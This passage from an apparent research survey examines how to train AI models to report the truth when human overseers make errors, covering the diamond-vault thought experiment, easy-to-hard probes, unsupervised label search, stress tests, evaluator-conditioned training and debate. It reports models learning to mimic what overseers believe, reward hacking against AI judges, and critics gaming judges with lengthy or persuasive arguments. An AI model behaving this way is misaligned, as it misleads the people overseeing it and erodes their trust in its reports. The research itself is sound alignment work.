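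A penalty for complexity can outweigh a small amount of systematic error in the labels. Suppose training minimises the share of answers that don't match the overseer's, plus this penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 higher for the human simulator than for the direct translator, the model learns the direct translator as long as the overseer is wrong on fewer than 1% of the training questions.

Christiano and colleagues answer that this advantage may not last. The complexity of a human simulator depends on how people think, which doesn't change as AI improves, while the complexity of a translator depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours. If the predictor represents the vault as the positions of atoms, translating those positions into "the diamond is in the room" may take a long set of rules. Once translation is more complex than simulation, the model learns the human simulator even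 from perfect labels.

They are more hopeful about penalising computation, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to work out from the footage what a person would believe. But if the training questions are easy for people to reason about, the simulator's extra work may be small, and training could still favour it.

The weak-to-strong experiments described earlier support both sides. Larger students copied fewer of a small supervisor's errors, but students copied the supervisor almost completely when each question included the supervisor's answer.

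Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples show only that failure is possible. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for even the worst case.

### Training only on questions the overseer can judge

Easy-to-hard training uses labels only for questions that the overseer can answer reliably, and relies on the model to apply what it learned to harder ones. This removes the overseer's errors from the training data, so the human simulator no longer scores higher than a reporter that answers truthfully, but it still scores equally well.

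Removing the errors is also hard, because an overseer doesn't know where its own blind spots are. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. People could then drop any question on which the critic made them doubt their judgement. Needing fewer labels also helps. If 10,000 labels are enough and one in 100,000 is wrong, there is a 90% chance that the training set contains no errors.

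Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested an extreme version. Their easy questions were statements about which of two numbers is larger, and their hard ones included solutions to maths problems and sequences of computer commands. They did not retrain the language model. Instead they trained a linear probe, which reads a truth score from the model's activations:

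truth score = w · (φ⁺ − φ⁻)

Here φ⁺ holds the activations when a claim is presented as true in the text, φ⁻ holds them when it is presented as false, and w is a list of weights. Training on the easy statements sets w, which is then used to score the hard ones. This works if the model represents truth the same way for both.

### Searching for labels that fit together

Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels from the overseer at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a dataset itself and then fine-tune it on the result. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

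U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P, the mutual predictability, is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label when given all the others. I is the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both marked correct. α sets the balance between P and I.

Suppose a model must label four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Only one claim in each pair can be true. Of the labelings that meet this constraint, the model assigns the highest probability to the one that marks honesty and correct code as more harmless, because each of these labels makes the other more likely.

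There are far too many possible labelings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, choosing whichever consistent labels score highest.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

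Accepting some bad changes early lets the search recover from a poor start. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and about a 2% chance at the thousandth.

These are the accuracies of Llama models after fine-tuning on different sets of labels:

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
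|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check maths solutions | 78.1% | not given | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spot common misconceptions | 92.0% | not given | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless answer | not given | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guess a blogger's gender | 80.5% | not given | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The last task matters most here because human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability that a model could not have learned reliably from their labels. The correct answers in the third row are majority votes of four people, so an error that most people share would count as correct.

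Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The ICM labels gave better results, although random errors are usually easier for a student to filter out. They attribute this to ICM's labels fitting the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the model would have made many of the remaining errors anyway.

In a larger test, they used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. They scored both assistants with another Anthropic reward model, so the test could miss faults that the reward models share.

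ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a related result as its main theorem: such methods succeed when the model's prior expectations are a good approximation to the process that generated the data.

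A few human labels can steer the search toward the right concept. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict the survey answers of different personas. The researchers asked people about the four answers with the lowest confidence, fixed those labels and ran the search again. Accuracy rose substantially for the three personas with the worst results but did not change significantly for the others.

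Searching for coherent labels can also favor a consistent set of false beliefs over the truth. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 90% when all the labels are true, and 95% when they all match what most people think. Over 100 questions, P is −10.5 for the truth and −5.1 for popular belief, so the search would select popular belief. The good result on common misconceptions suggests that this doesn't happen with familiar ones, perhaps because the pretraining text often includes corrections of them, but it can't include corrections of mistakes that nobody has noticed.

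### Stress tests

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets are too easy for both approaches. In those datasets, truth is often the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tried them on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

They replaced ICM with a method that takes less compute and produces similarly accurate labels by repeatedly feeding the model's own answers back to it as examples. They also tested probes that need no labels. One, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for weights that give the "true" and "false" versions of each claim confident and opposite scores. Another uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the two versions differ most.

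To introduce a feature that could be confused with truth, the team added a line to each maths problem saying that a professor favoured one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. The professor's opinion is the closest of these to the diamond problem, because the probe or prompt can end up tracking what somebody believes rather than what is true.

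When the team asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This included the easy-to-hard probe, whose training labels contained no errors and had nothing to do with politics.

Imbalanced training data had less predictable effects. The CCS and PCA probes did much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions than when trained on a balanced set, but the researchers were surprised to find that they did as well or better when trained only on wrong ones.

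The results were worse for detecting malicious computer commands, a task where most real examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a malicious sequence of commands as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which never used them, scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Avoiding the command examples removed the imbalance problem, but the probe's success then depended on how well the model's representation of truth carried over from comparing numbers.

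The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give the opinions middling scores and keep its extreme scores for the maths. The team measured

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

for an equal mixture of the two. This is 50% if maths and opinions get the same spread of scores, and 100% if every opinion gets the average maths score. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that were good at telling right maths from wrong. A probe that had trained on correct labels, with opinions marked as halfway between true and false, separated the two well. The model's activations therefore contained the distinction, and the other methods failed to find it.

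Canavan and colleagues combined methods in the hope of better results, but no combination worked reliably on all three challenges. They built ensembles of at least 128 probes and weighted each probe by its agreement with the rest or by its score on the easy questions. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods whose answers about the politicians followed accuracy more than political leaning. Training one probe on both easy labels and unlabeled hard examples also helped in some cases.

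The tests leave out fine-tuning and methods such as the confidence loss, and some of the datasets are artificial. But the failures are informative because the researchers had correct answers and could detect them. A developer who used these methods on questions that nobody can answer would see confident, consistent labels whether or not the labels were correct.

### Describing the overseer's faults to the model

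If developers know how their overseer goes wrong, they can tell the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they use the trained model, they describe an ideal evaluator instead and rely on the model to adjust its answers.

This could remove a systematic error. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees, a source described as "100% faulty" reports 18.5, and one described as "50% faulty" reports 19.25. A model that learns this trend would report 20 for a source described as "0% faulty", although it never saw one. If both sources also read 1 degree too high and this error isn't included in the descriptions, the model would report 21.

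Harris and colleagues tried the method in two small experiments. In the political one, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on articles with a progressive or conservative slant, either strong or moderate. Each training prompt included a label naming the slant. At test time, they used the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training.

The other experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check one-digit sums. The prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility, s. When the user's sum was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test prompts described an evaluator with s = 0.

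The researchers compared the method with ordinary training on the same data and with a version in which the descriptions were shuffled:

| | No descriptions | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Refusals to answer political questions | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| False-positive rate on sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
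| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

The shuffled descriptions brought no benefit, so the gains came from the content of the correct ones. In the political experiment, though, the method recovered only about half of the even-handedness that the slanted articles had removed. A Claude model did the grading and a related model had written the articles, which might have influenced the scores. The results on sums varied widely. In six of nine runs, the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with wrong sums.

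The sums experiment was also a fairly easy test of whether a model can adjust to a better evaluator than any it has seen. Whenever s was below 1, the model was already rewarded more for correcting the user than for agreeing, so it had direct practice at being honest with strict evaluators and only had to do the same with a slightly stricter one. In the political experiment, the ideal lay between slants the model had seen. Neither experiment included an error that every evaluator made, which is the case that matters most when nobody can check the answers.

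### Helping the overseer judge

Another approach is to reduce the overseer's errors before they enter the labels. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this amplified oversight in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and make it part of Google DeepMind's first line of defence against misaligned AI. In the simplest form, an AI critic points out flaws in an answer before the overseer judges it. In another form, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers.

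Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, provide the best recent measurement of how debate works in training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model wrote a solution and then, in a separate role, a critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the solution was right. The reward for the solution was r, the share of votes that accepted it, and the reward for the critique was 1 − r.

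| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while rewards kept rising, as in the earlier experiments on judges. When the critic was added, the judge stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and accuracy held near its peak. This stability is arguably more important than the narrower gap, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks.

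The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also restrict what a critic can explain.

Critics help only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles without training them. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7–16 points in three pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no clear difference in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did less checking of their own after seeing a critique. Almost all of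 the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. With only five pairs, the importance of these two conditions is a hypothesis, but a developer could check in advance whether both hold by using problems with known answers.

Debate can help human judges too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about it. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single AI system arguing for one answer did not improve it. The gain is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%,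 though that drop could be due to chance.

Debate also fails to correct some of people's systematic errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, rely on fallacies or exploit first impressions. Verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary arguments might have less effect. But training a model would select for persuasive arguments in much the same way.

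Christiano and colleagues accept that assistance can greatly extend what people can judge, but doubt that it can always be enough. Training a network to predict how a protein folds may take far less computation than training a system that can explain why it folds that way. If so, the predictor will sometimes contain relevant information that the available explanations leave out.

### What each method assumes about the errors

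All of these methods replace the assumption that the overseer is right with a weaker one:

| Method | What must be true of the overseer's errors |
|---|---|
| Training on all the overseer's labels | They are too rare, or too hard to predict, to be worth learning |
| Easy-to-hard training | The overseer can tell which questions are free of them, and the model doesn't learn to predict the overseer from those questions |
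| Unsupervised elicitation | They can be of any kind, but the false beliefs behind them must not be more prominent or coherent to the model than the truth |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Developers can describe them, and they vary enough in training for the model to learn what the descriptions mean |
| Critiques and debate | They disappear when someone points out the flaw, and a critic can't easily cause new ones |

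The diamond example shows how these assumptions could fail. Suppose a thief fakes the footage using a property of the camera's electronics that no person knows about. Easy-to-hard training would have used only thefts that people could recognise, so both reporters would have passed. An unsupervised search might settle on "the diamond looks safe", which is also consistent and easy to predict. Evaluation-conditioned training could describe an evaluator who is never fooled, but its examples would have covered only the tricks that developers had thought of.

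Of these, only a critic could give people new evidence about this theft. It would have to be trained to look for the tampering, and people would have to be able to test its explanation of the electronics. If they couldn't test it, they would have to decide whether to believe it, and rewarding the critic for winning would also encourage it to invent tampering.
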